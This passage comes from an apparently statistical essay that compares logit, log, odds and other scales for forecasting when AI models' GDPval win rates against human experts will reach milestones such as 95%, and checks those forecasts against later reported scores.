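The raw and odds lines can also fall below 0%. Extended back to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the raw line gives that model a win rate of −20%. The odds line can't exceed 100%, but it gives negative odds to any model released before March 2024, which puts GPT-4's win rate at −126%. The log line can't fall below 0%, and only the logit line stays within both limits. For forecasts of rising scores, only the upper limit matters, so the odds scale passes the test in practice.

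### Counting the human's wins instead

The human wins every comparison that the AI doesn't win or tie. The three frontier models' scores of 12.5%, 35.2% and 47.6% therefore correspond to human win rates of 87.5%, 64.8% and 52.4%, and an AI score of 95% corresponds to a human win rate of 5%. Statisticians build this symmetry into their models of contests. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general framework in which one competitor's win must have the same probability as the other's loss.

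A forecast should respect the same symmetry, but two of the four scales don't. On the log scale, the human win rates become −0.134, −0.434 and −0.646. The line through them is ln(1 − p) = −0.1205 − 0.3955t, and it reaches ln 0.05, or −2.9957, at

t = (2.9957 − 0.1205) / 0.3955 ≈ 7.27 years,

which is August 2031. On the odds scale, the human's wins per loss are 7.00, 1.84 and 1.10. The line is 6.891 − 4.980t, and it falls to 5/95, or 0.053, after 1.37 years, in September 2025.

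| Scale | 95% date from the AI's wins | 95% date from the human's wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | May 2027 | May 2027 | none |
| Log | March 2026 | August 2031 | 5 years 5 months |
| Odds | January 2057 | September 2025 | 31 years 4 months |
| Logit | August 2027 | August 2027 | none |

The two log forecasts both describe exponential change. One has the AI's win rate tripling every year, and the other has the human's win rate shrinking by a third every year. Both seem like reasonable summaries of the same three scores, but their dates are more than five years apart.

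The odds scale does worse. Its forecast date goes from the latest of the four to the earliest, and its line implies that humans will win no comparisons four days after it reaches 95%. It also puts the 50% milestone in July 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%.

The raw and logit scales pass because replacing the AI's win rate with the human's only flips the chart upside down. The human's percentage is 100 minus the AI's, and the human's logit is the AI's with the sign reversed. The fitted line flips with the points, so the crossing date doesn't change. In general, a scale g passes if g(1 − p) equals a constant minus g(p), where p is the win rate as a fraction.

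### A contest between two strengths

The usual account of such contests is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo first documented it in 1928, in work on rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths. With A for the AI's strength and H for the human's,

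p = A / (A + H), so p / (1 − p) = A / H.

In a discussion of the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the Bradley–Terry model as a raffle. Each player puts some tickets into a hat, and a single draw decides the winner. The post uses an analogy from research on the board game Hex, in which each player draws one random number per unit of strength and the highest number wins. If the AI has strength A and its opponent has strength H, each of the A + H numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI wins with probability A/(A + H).

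Taking logarithms of the odds gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln A − ln H.

Now suppose that H is fixed and that the AI's strength grows by a constant factor each year, so that A = A₀e^(kt). Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(A₀ / H) + kt,

which is a straight line on the logit scale with slope k. The fitted slope of 1.490 means that the AI's strength multiplies by about 4.4 a year.

In this derivation, the comparison model, p = A/(A + H), converts strengths into a win rate and does not involve time. The line is straight because of the growth assumption, A = A₀e^(kt), which is a separate claim about AI progress. A fixed H is fairly reasonable for GDPval, because the AI competes against work that professionals have already produced.

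With a single opponent, the comparison model can't be tested on its own, because some series of strengths will reproduce any set of AI win rates exactly. It becomes testable only when several competitors face one another. As Fang and colleagues explain, n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates, and the model has only n − 1 free strengths to fit them. GDPval's first results covered seven AI models and the human experts, so there were 28 pairs and seven free strengths. But the published win rates cover only the seven pairs that include the human experts, and seven strengths can always fit seven win rates.

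A real test of the logit scale would compare the AI models directly with each other. Hamilton and colleagues derive Bradley–Terry from a rule proposed by Good in 1955, under which A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Opus 4.1 has odds of 0.908 against the human and GPT-4o has 0.143, so Opus 4.1 should have odds of about 6.4 against GPT-4o and beat it 86% of the time. If the actual rate were very different, the case for the logit would be weaker. Bradley–Terry also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

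Ties complicate the derivation slightly. In the Rao–Kupper model, one of the extensions that Fang and colleagues list, the AI's odds of winning or tying are θA/H, where θ is larger when graders call draws more often. The logit of the wins-or-ties rate is then ln A − ln H + ln θ, so the line stays straight as long as θ is constant. But OpenAI's published rates for clear wins and for wins or ties suggest that ln θ rose from about 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.45 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The wins-or-ties rate rose by 1.35 logits between the two models, and about 0.38 of that came from more frequent ties rather than greater strength. At 1.49 logits a year, that is about three months of progress.

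### Why would strength grow by a constant factor?

The best argument for the logit scale comes from computing power. In the Hex research, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games. That is odds of 2 to 1, so doubling the compute doubled the agent's strength, as measured by its odds of winning. If compute grows by a constant factor every year and strength grows in proportion, the logit of the win rate rises in a straight line.

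It is unclear how far this carries over to professional work. In the discussion of *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a commenter noted that steady exponential growth in strength roughly matches chess programs since 2007, but the evidence was a chart from GPT-5. Compute that doubles every 18 months would have produced somewhat faster progress than the chart showed. The GDPval line requires strength to double every five and a half months, more than three times as fast as that compute. Cheaper hardware couldn't explain this alone, so bigger budgets, better training and better tools would have to make up the difference, and they would have to keep compounding too.

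*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that winning odds aren't the same thing as ability. A model that beats another on coding tasks with odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't 1,000 times better at coding. The essay does accept that ratios of strength are meaningful, since doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent.

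This is a good reason not to say that AI gets 4.4 times better at professional work every year. It matters less for the forecast, because the milestone is itself a win rate and the forecaster doesn't need to know how much ability a given win rate reflects. Still, if strength means only the odds of winning, nobody can measure it separately to check whether it grows by a constant factor.

### When would odds be the right scale?

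Suppose the AI's strength grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor, so that A = A₀ + ct. The odds, A/H, then rise in a straight line, so the odds scale is the right one.

In terms of the raffle, give the human 100 tickets. The two fitted lines then give the AI this many:

| Date | Constant factor (logit line) | Constant amount (odds line) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 | 12 |
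| May 2025 | 63 | 69 |
| May 2026 | 279 | 127 |
| May 2027 | 1,239 | 185 |
| 1,900 tickets (a 95% win rate) | August 2027 | January 2057 |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart, and the data end soon after them.

Constant additive growth in the AI's strength would also make it acceptable that the odds scale fails the swap test. The AI improves while the human stays the same, so there would be a reason to count wins per loss rather than losses per win. No similar argument supports the raw and log scales. A straight-line rise to 100% would require the AI's strength to become infinite in July 2027 on the raw scale and in April 2026 on the log scale.

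People who recommend odds, however, usually don't have additive growth in mind. In the discussion under the Splained post, one participant proposed keeping exponential forecasts below 100% by dividing each percentage by its complement and fitting the exponential to the result. An exponential in the odds is a straight line in the log odds, or logit. Fitting that line to the three GDPval scores gives August 2027 for 95%, whereas additive growth in the odds gives January 2057.

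A reader of the newsletter by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, made a similar case. The reader considered a score of 93% "about twice as good" as 87%, because the odds rise from 6.7 to 13.3. Another reader replied that halving the error rate gives much the same answer, and here it does, since errors fall by nearly half, from 13% to 7%. Someone who thinks each doubling of the odds is an equal step forward should plot the logit, which spaces doublings equally.

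Odds are a sensible unit for comparing two high scores. But a straight line in odds assumes that the odds rise by the same amount in each equal period of time, and neither discussion gives a reason to expect that.

### A precedent from technology forecasting

Forecasters drew straight lines on the logit scale long before AI benchmarks existed. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, studied how new technologies replace old ones. In their model, if f is the new technology's market share, f/(1 − f) grows by a constant factor each year, so its logarithm, the logit of f, follows a straight line. They reported that the formula fitted a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well".

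The formula is the same as for GDPval, and forecasters use it the same way, extrapolating from an early rise from a few percent to a date for near-complete replacement. Past substitutions show that a bounded share can follow a logistic curve through most of its range.

The causes may be quite different, though. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, treat substitution as imitation, where people adopt a product partly because others have. This explains why growth is fastest in the middle, when there are many adopters to copy and many people who have yet to adopt. Nothing similar happens in GDPval, because winning 40% of comparisons doesn't help a model win the next one.

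Even for markets, the logistic curve was in use before there was a theory to explain it. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* extended the Fisher–Pry model to several competing technologies with different investment costs, and used nuclear energy as an example forecast. Spinrad's *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* discussed Peterka's work and concluded that substitution was well established but the theoretical basis for its logistic form was not. The precedent therefore supports the logit because it has often worked for market shares, but adds little to the Bradley–Terry argument for why it should work for a win rate.

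Curves other than the logistic have also worked. Metcalfe (2005), in the *Journal of Technology Transfer*, describes a family of S-curves, including the Gompertz, that compete with the logistic as summaries of how innovations spread. Easingwood and colleagues' model can be symmetric or asymmetric, depending on how the effect of imitation changes over time.

### Probit and Gompertz curves

The closest alternative to the logit is the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Both can be derived by assuming that each piece of work has a true quality, that the grader perceives it with random error, and that the grader prefers whichever piece seems better. Hamilton and colleagues show that normally distributed errors lead to the probit, while errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, lead to Bradley–Terry and the logit. In either case, the win rate plotted on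 the matching scale follows a straight line if the AI's true quality rises by a constant amount each year.

Quality here corresponds to ln A, where A is strength, so adding a constant to quality multiplies strength by a constant. The additive growth that favours odds is growth in A itself. Someone who calls AI progress "linear" and someone who calls it "exponential" may therefore be describing the same straight line on the logit scale.

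The probit passes the first two tests and arguably the third, so these tests alone don't favor either the probit or the logit. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar fits. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested seven transformations and twelve prediction methods on 2,604 scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The best method using the logit and the best using the probit tied, with a median error of 4.62 percentage points. Filling in missing scores is a different task from forecasting dates, but it tests whether a transformation makes scores behave more regularly.

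The Gompertz curve is p = exp(−e^−(a + bt)), which is a straight line when the vertical axis shows −ln(−ln p). It stays between 0% and 100% but isn't symmetric. It grows fastest at about 37% and approaches 100% more slowly than it left 0%. Fitting it to the human's win rate instead gives the mirror image for the AI's win rate, which grows fastest at about 63% and approaches 100% very quickly.

These are the dates for the three frontier models:

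| Curve | 75% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (logit) | May 2026 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| Probit | June 2026 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| Gompertz, AI's wins | October 2026 | November 2028 | November 2030 |
| Gompertz, human's wins | March 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

Replacing the logit with the probit hardly matters for milestones up to 95%. It moves the 95% date by about a month, the 99% date by five months and the 99.9% date by 13 months. The gap widens because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic.

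The Gompertz curve fails the swap test because its two versions reach 95% more than two years apart. The version fitted to the human's wins fits best of all the curves considered so far, missing every score by less than 0.2 percentage points, but with only three data points that is no reason to prefer it. Keeping a curve between 0% and 100% isn't enough to determine the date, since these four bounded curves reach 95% anywhere from October 2026 to November 2028.

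An asymmetric curve could still be right. If the last few tasks were unusually hard for AI, progress would slow near the top more than the logistic curve predicts. But a forecaster who chooses the Gompertz curve needs to explain why the AI's win rate, rather than the human's, should follow it.

### Fitting wins and losses directly

All the lines so far come from ordinary least squares on transformed scores. This method fails when a model's win rate is 0% or 100%, because the logits of those scores are infinite. Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly inward before transforming them, but the size of that adjustment can affect a forecast.

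Suppose GDPval had also included a model released in May 2023 that scored 0%. If the forecaster replaces the zero with 1%, the logit line through the four points reaches 95% in January 2027. Replacing it with 0.1%, an equally arbitrary choice, moves the date seven months earlier, to June 2026.

Binomial regression avoids the choice. It keeps the same logistic curve but fits it to counts of wins and losses, choosing the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. For a model with w wins in n comparisons and a predicted win rate of p, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

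w ln p + (n − w) ln(1 − p).

When w is zero, the log-likelihood is n ln(1 − p), which is finite for any prediction below 100%. In the four-model example, binomial regression gives a forecast of April 2027 without adjusting the zero. It also automatically gives noisier logits less weight, and it suits the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Hamilton and colleagues note, implies binomial counts for each pair of competitors.

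For the three actual GDPval scores, the method brings the 95% date forward by only five days, the same as the weighted fit did. Because a model's 1,980 comparisons aren't independent, the forecaster should give every model the same n, smaller than 1,980, which widens the error bars without moving the line.

Binomial regression becomes more useful as win rates approach 0% or 100%, or when models have faced different numbers of comparisons. The forecaster still has to choose between a logit, a probit and an asymmetric curve, and binomial regression won't correct a poor choice.

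### What raw percentages are good for

The raw scale fails the first test and doesn't correspond to any plausible pattern of growth in strength. However, it passes the swap test and works well over short distances, since it stays close to the logit between about 20% and 80%. It is also easier to understand, because "up 28 percentage points a year" needs no explanation, unlike "up 1.49 logits a year".

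A straight line can also do better than a more complex curve that is wrong. The Splained post favours the logistic overall, but judges by eye that a straight line would fit the GPQA Diamond scores better than Mollick's exponential. The exponential overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models on that chart.

Percentages are often the right unit for practical consequences, too. In the time-savings formula of Patwardhan and colleagues, the expert redoes every task that the AI loses, so each additional percentage point saves about four minutes per task. A rise from 94% to 95% therefore saves as much time as a rise from 40% to 41%, although it is more than four times as large on the logit scale.

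*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, warns against extending trend lines on most benchmarks because their scores combine arbitrary mixtures of tasks. It names GDPval as a possible partial exception because OpenAI tried to sample knowledge work representatively and a win rate has a clear meaning. That supports reading GDPval's percentages at face value, but their growth can still slow as they near 100%. A forecaster can therefore fit the trend line in logits and convert it back to percentages for the reader.

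## When does a straight line on the logit scale mislead?

A GDPval score averages 220 tasks of different difficulty, comes from graders who often disagree, and counts ties as successes for the AI, so it is more complicated than the single contest between two strengths used to justify the logit scale. A straight line also requires the AI's strength to grow by the same factor every year. With GDPval's numbers, a block of very hard tasks or a change in the pace of progress could move the 95% date by years, and a ceiling on the score could mean that AI never reaches 95%. The treatment of ties matters less but can still shift the date by several months.

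### Tasks of mixed difficulty

Let the AI's skill, θ, be the logarithm of its strength, and let a task's difficulty, d, be the logarithm of the human's strength on that task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)). On any single task, the logit of the win rate is θ − d, which rises in a straight line with skill. But the benchmark score is the average of the win rates on all the tasks. When the tasks differ in difficulty, that average isn't a logistic function of skill, so its logit doesn't rise in a straight line.

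Suppose half the tasks are 2 logits easier than average and half are 2 logits harder. At skill 0, the AI completes 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, so its score is 50%. Most results are already fairly predictable, so a little extra skill changes few of them, and the logit of the score rises by only 0.42 per unit of skill. A line with that slope reaches 95%, a logit of 2.944, at a skill of 2.944 / 0.42 ≈ 7.0. The forecast is too late, because the AI actually reaches 95% at a skill of 4.2, when it completes almost all the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones.

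A straight line can also forecast a score too early. Suppose 90% of tasks have difficulty 0 and 10% have difficulty 8. At skill 0 the score is 45%, and extending the logit-scale trend from there in a straight line puts 95% at a skill of 3.5. At that skill, the AI completes 97% of the easier tasks but only 1% of the hard ones, so its actual score is about 87%. It reaches 95% only at a skill of about 8, when it completes half of the hard tasks.

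The table converts these errors into time, assuming the logit of the score is rising by 1.49 a year when the forecaster draws the line, as in the fit to the three frontier models. It also includes a case where difficulty follows a bell curve.

| Task difficulty | Skill at 95%, by the line | True skill at 95% | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 9 months too late |
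| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2 months too late |
| 90% at 0, 10% at 8 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 2 years 9 months too early |

In general, the logit of the score p rises by 1 − V/(p(1 − p)) per unit of skill, where V is the variance of the win rates across tasks. The agreement between GDPval's graders gives a rough upper limit for V. Two grades of the same piece of work correlate at about 0.4, so differences between pieces of work account for about 40% of the variance in grades. Some of those differences are between attempts at the same task, so V/(p(1 − p)) is probably no more than 0.4. The bell curve in the table has a ratio of 0.39, close to that limit. So if difficulty varies smoothly, the logit line should be off by only a couple of months.

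*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar approximation. It puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by giving each benchmark a logistic curve with its own difficulty and slope. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A flatter curve can represent a smooth spread of difficulty, but no slope can represent a separate block of very hard tasks.

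Early scores wouldn't reveal such a block either, because the hard tasks in the third row of the table contribute less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the score at skill 0. Grader agreement wouldn't reveal it, because V/(p(1 − p)) is only 0.09 there.

Difficulty varies within GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A quarter of the public tasks take 10 hours or more, and the longest takes 100. Some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models were close to parity with the experts. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat the human at software development, but models seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships or working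 out what a client wants.

Results by file format show roughly how large these differences are. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists win rates for Opus 4.1 of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint files and 50% on other formats. The article suggests that graders may prefer neat layout even when the content is no better. Plain text trails the "other" category by 1.8 logits, or about 15 months of progress at the fitted rate.

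A lag of that size causes little error if it affects few tasks. If 10% of tasks were 1.8 logits harder than the rest, the line would give a 95% date only about two weeks too early. Tasks that are 5 or 10 logits harder would cause a much larger error, and they can go unnoticed in an average for a whole file format or occupation.

Results by file format also show that a single skill number is a simplification. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text, which was better than Opus 4.1, and 36% on Excel files, which was worse. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in Claude models, which did better than their framework predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The GDPval frontier line runs through two OpenAI models and then an Anthropic model, so part of its last step may reflect a different mix of strengths.

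### A ceiling below 100%

If some tasks are impossible, the score has a ceiling, c, below 100%. The logistic curve becomes p = c/(1 + e^−(a + bt)), and the forecaster fits a straight line to the logit of p/c instead of p.

With a ceiling of 90%, the three frontier scores are 13.9%, 39.1% and 52.9% of the maximum, and their logits are −1.825, −0.443 and 0.116. The fitted line is −1.836 + 1.558t. A score of 75% is 83.3% of the maximum, which has a logit of 1.609, so the line reaches it at

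t = (1.609 + 1.836) / 1.558 ≈ 2.21 years,

in late July 2026 instead of late May. It never reaches 95%. The same calculation for other ceilings gives these dates:

| Ceiling | 50% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Sep 2025 | May 2026 | Nov 2026 | Aug 2027 |
| 95% | Sep 2025 | Jun 2026 | Jan 2027 | never |
| 90% | Sep 2025 | Jul 2026 | May 2027 | never |
| 82% | Sep 2025 | Nov 2026 | never | never |

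Assuming a 90% ceiling barely changes the forecast date for reaching 50%. A forecaster can't tell from the early scores whether a ceiling exists, because the curve fits them about equally well either way. Its typical miss on the three frontier scores is 0.8 percentage points with the ceiling and 0.6 without it. Any reason to expect a ceiling therefore has to come from how the benchmark works.

Faulty tasks are one possible reason, as Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark limit the highest score a model can get. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) tested the web links in GDPval's public tasks and found that two tasks had broken links. Losing both tasks every time would lower AI's ceiling by only about 1 percentage point, though Brand and Burnham expect more links to break.

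They also found that about 5% of the tasks are written as if it were still an earlier date. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. Later models can look up what happened, so these tasks may have become easier, which would make progress look slightly faster than it was.

### Does disagreement between graders impose a ceiling?

Grading errors could impose a much lower ceiling. GDPval's graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half in agreement with a win or a loss. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each grader independently gets it wrong with the same probability, e. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

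(1 − e)² + e² = 0.708, which gives e ≈ 0.178.

An AI whose work was always better would then win only 1 − e, or about 82%, of comparisons. If this model were right, no AI could score 95% on GDPval.

But actual scores fall outside the model's range at both ends. The benchmark directory LLM Reference lists a GDPval score of 84.9% that OpenAI reported in April 2026, which is above the model's ceiling. Under the model, an AI whose work was always worse would still win 18% of comparisons, yet GPT-4o scored 12.5%, more than two standard errors below that minimum.

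Graders disagree most when two pieces of work are close in quality, so the main mistake is to assume a constant error rate. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more often about the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a human's. Agreement should rise again once the AI's work is clearly better than the human's.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for disagreement between graders. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning every comparison, two independent graders agree half the time. If it has a 95% chance, they agree 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90% of the time. Putting an 82% ceiling on a Bradley–Terry curve would therefore count the same disagreement twice.

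The symmetric-error model also leaves out ties and differences in taste. A wins-or-ties score counts every tie in the AI's favor, so a grader who can't choose between two pieces of work raises the score. As Transformer points out, graders may also weigh accuracy, appearance and usability differently. Such differences could put a real ceiling on the score. If one grader in 20 always preferred something that only the human's work offered, the AI could never score above 95%. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how common such graders are.

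When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losses, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the ratings. This doesn't show that the original graders were unfair to AI, because the agreement rate alone predicts almost the same figure. Two graders disagree 29.2% of the time. In half of those cases, or 14.6% of all comparisons, the first prefers the human's work and the second prefers the AI's. Dividing 14.6% by GPT-5's loss rate of 61% gives 24%.

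Reversing 23% of the losses would raise GPT-5's score from 39% to 53%. But by the same reasoning, new graders would also reverse about 37% of its wins, which would bring the score back to roughly 39%. The re-rating is further evidence that graders disagree, but it doesn't show that they are biased against AI or that their errors are symmetric.

Majority verdicts would reduce the effect of random errors. If three graders each erred independently 17.8% of the time, their majority would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the ceiling in the symmetric-error model would rise from 82% to 92%. GDPval already has three graders for each attempt, so OpenAI could calculate a majority score without collecting new grades.

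### Counting ties

A tie can count as a win, half a win or a loss. The table applies each rule to the rates OpenAI published for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the second of which tied far more often than GPT-5. The last column shows how long it would take to get from GPT-5.2 Thinking's score to 95% at 1.49 logits a year.

| A tie counts as | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gain in logits | Years to 95% |
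|---|---|---|---|---|
| A win | 38.8% | 70.9% | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Half a win | 37.2% | 60.4% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| A loss | 35.5% | 49.8% | 0.59 | 2.0 |

Counting ties as wins rather than losses more than doubles the apparent progress between the two models. It also changes the wait for 95% by about seven months, even though the last column assumes the same rate of progress in every row.

Counting ties differently also changes the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of GPT-5.2 for harder questions, ties less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, so its lead is 0.16 logits if ties count as wins and 0.41 if they count as losses.

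The win-or-tie rate measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the human's, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use it. Counting each tie as half a win is better for comparing strengths, because it treats both sides equally. OpenAI's "no ties" rates are within 1 percentage point of the rates calculated this way.

With 21% of comparisons tied, a model's clear-win rate can't exceed 79%, so it can reach 95% only if ties become much rarer. They may not, because, as Brand and Burnham point out, some tasks may leave so little room to improve on the human's work that even a perfect answer might only tie. They therefore consider the wins-or-ties rate the most informative. A forecaster can reasonably choose any of the three counts, but should use the same one for every model and for the milestone.

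### A constant pace

Even if every task were equally difficult and every grade correct, the forecast would still depend on the assumption that AI gains the same number of logits every year. Changing the scale can't justify that assumption, because the pace depends on research, computing power and companies' decisions about what to release.

Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend of frontier capabilities and found some evidence that the pace has already changed once. They estimate that growth nearly doubled, from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards. In their model, the logit of a benchmark score rises in proportion to capability, so doubling the pace doubles the slope of the logit line.

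The evidence for this break isn't conclusive. The increase fell just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues used as their threshold, and their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. But all three GDPval frontier models came after the break, so if it was real, the line through them describes only the faster period.

A similar change after August 2025 would have a large effect on the forecast. Starting from the fitted line's value on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.1, these are the dates for 95%:

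| Pace after August 2025 | Logits a year | 95% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 times as fast | 2.91 | August 2026 |
| Unchanged | 1.49 | August 2027 |
| 1.95 times as slow | 0.76 | August 2029 |

The three-year range is about ten times the gap between the raw and logit dates for 95%.

Progress could slow if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would then add about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the overall frontier trend. Reducing the GDPval slope in the same proportion would delay the forecast date for reaching 95% until May 2029. The 0.3 estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

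Progress could also speed up as AI takes over more AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be considerably faster, partly because more useful AI accelerates AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March. Both cases concern software and general AI progress, and the pace there could change more than the pace on GDPval.

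Release dates are another source of error, because a company can hold back a finished model or release it early. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 two months later with the same score, the logit line would reach 95% in December 2027, four months later than it does now.

Scores also depend on how testers set up a model. In the revised version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that more reasoning effort raised scores by up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 points for GPT-5. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files and formatting carefully raised its win rate by 5 points. Near GPT-5's score of 39%, 5 points is about 0.2 logits, or seven weeks of progress at the fitted rate.

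## Which scale has predicted later scores best?

On GDPval, the log line came closest on average to the scores OpenAI published between December 2025 and April 2026, but by April its forecast exceeded 100%. The logit line was closest in April, but 13 points too low, and the odds line did worst throughout. On other benchmarks, logistic forecasts have been both too high and too low. Most direct comparisons between scales test how well each scale fills in missing scores, which is easier than forecasting future ones.

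### The four GDPval lines against later scores

The table shows the scores that the four lines fitted to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 predict for three later OpenAI models at their release dates. All scores count both wins and ties.

| Model | Release date | Actual score | Raw | Log | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 December 2025 | 70.9% | 55.6% | 70.8% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
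| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 83.0% | 61.9% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 84.9% | 65.6% | 105.5% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Average miss (points) | | | 18.6 | 9.6 | 26.3 | 13.0 |

The first date comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 and the last from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it promised to keep GPT-5.2 Thinking available for three months, until 5 June 2026, which implies a release date of 5 March. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also date GPT-5.4 to March in their list of models.

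The log line was almost exact in December, 8 points too high in March and 21 points too high in April. Capping it at 100% would reduce the April error to 15 points, still more than the logit line's 13. The other three lines were too low every time.

GPT-5.4 was the first of these models to pass 75%, in March 2026. The log line's forecast date for 75% was about two months too early, the logit line's was nearly three months too late, the raw line's almost six months too late and the odds line's more than three years too late. The log line's date was nearly right, because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 74.1% in December 2025.

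The log line did much worse at predicting when models would score 95%. It predicted mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.4 had just scored 83.0% at that point, and GPT-5.5 was still 10 points short of 95% five weeks later.

### Did OpenAI measure the scores in the same way?

The December result seems comparable with the original ones. OpenAI says that expert human judges graded GPT-5.2, and it lists 38.8% for GPT-5, almost the same as the 39.0% in the GDPval paper. But OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacked, so part of the gain may come from better tools rather than a better model.

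In the two later announcements, OpenAI describes the benchmark in similar terms, as well-specified knowledge work in 44 occupations, but doesn't say who graded the work, how many tasks the models attempted or whether the prompts had changed. OpenAI does report that it ran GPT-5.4 at a reasoning effort called "xhigh" and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level, so some of the 12-point gain between them may come from the extra effort. GPT-5.5 also ran at xhigh, which makes its score easier to compare with GPT-5.4's.

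The Pro models' results suggest how noisy the scores are. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the version for harder questions, yet it scored 82.3%, 2.6 points below plain GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored a point below plain GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 3.2 points above GPT-5.2 Thinking. With n = 220, a cautious count of the independent comparisons, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. We can therefore infer little about the pace of progress from the 1.9-point gain between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

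Sampling error is less likely to explain the logit line's misses. Allowing for error in the three original scores and the new one, the misses are 2.2, 3.1 and 2.6 standard errors for December, March and April. They aren't independent, because all three forecasts come from the same line, but together they suggest that something changed after August 2025. The log line's main problem is that its April forecast, roughly 105%, is an impossible score. By the same calculation, that miss is only 1.3 standard errors, because the forecast had a margin of about 17 points either way.

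Ties could explain most of the logit line's error in December. GPT-5.2 Thinking tied in 21% of comparisons, while Opus 4.1 seems to have tied in only about 4%, if Epoch AI's 44% for that model is its rate of clear wins. Under the Rao–Kupper model of ties, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 63% if graders had called ties as rarely as they did for Opus 4.1. Against that score, the logit line would be 3 points too low, the raw line 7 points too low and the log line 8 points too high. OpenAI reports only a combined rate of wins and ties for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so their scores can't be corrected in the same way.

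### Why the log line's success is weak evidence

From August 2025 to April 2026, the frontier score rose at an average rate of 2.55 logits a year, about 1.7 times the fitted pace of 1.49. When progress is faster than expected, the curves that forecast the fastest progress look best, even if their shape is wrong. The log line forecast the fastest progress of the four curves.

The line's shape was wrong because it implied that progress would accelerate, from 64 percentage points a year between August and December to 88 between December and March. Progress actually slowed, from 66 points a year to 53.

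The near-perfect forecast for December also depends on the choice of models. If the line ends with GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.1, the log forecasts become 59% for December, 74% for March and 84% for April. The December forecast is then 12 points too low, and the April one is almost exact. The log line is still more accurate than the other three on all three dates, but it passes 100% in late June 2026, so it would not have stayed accurate for long with either set of models.

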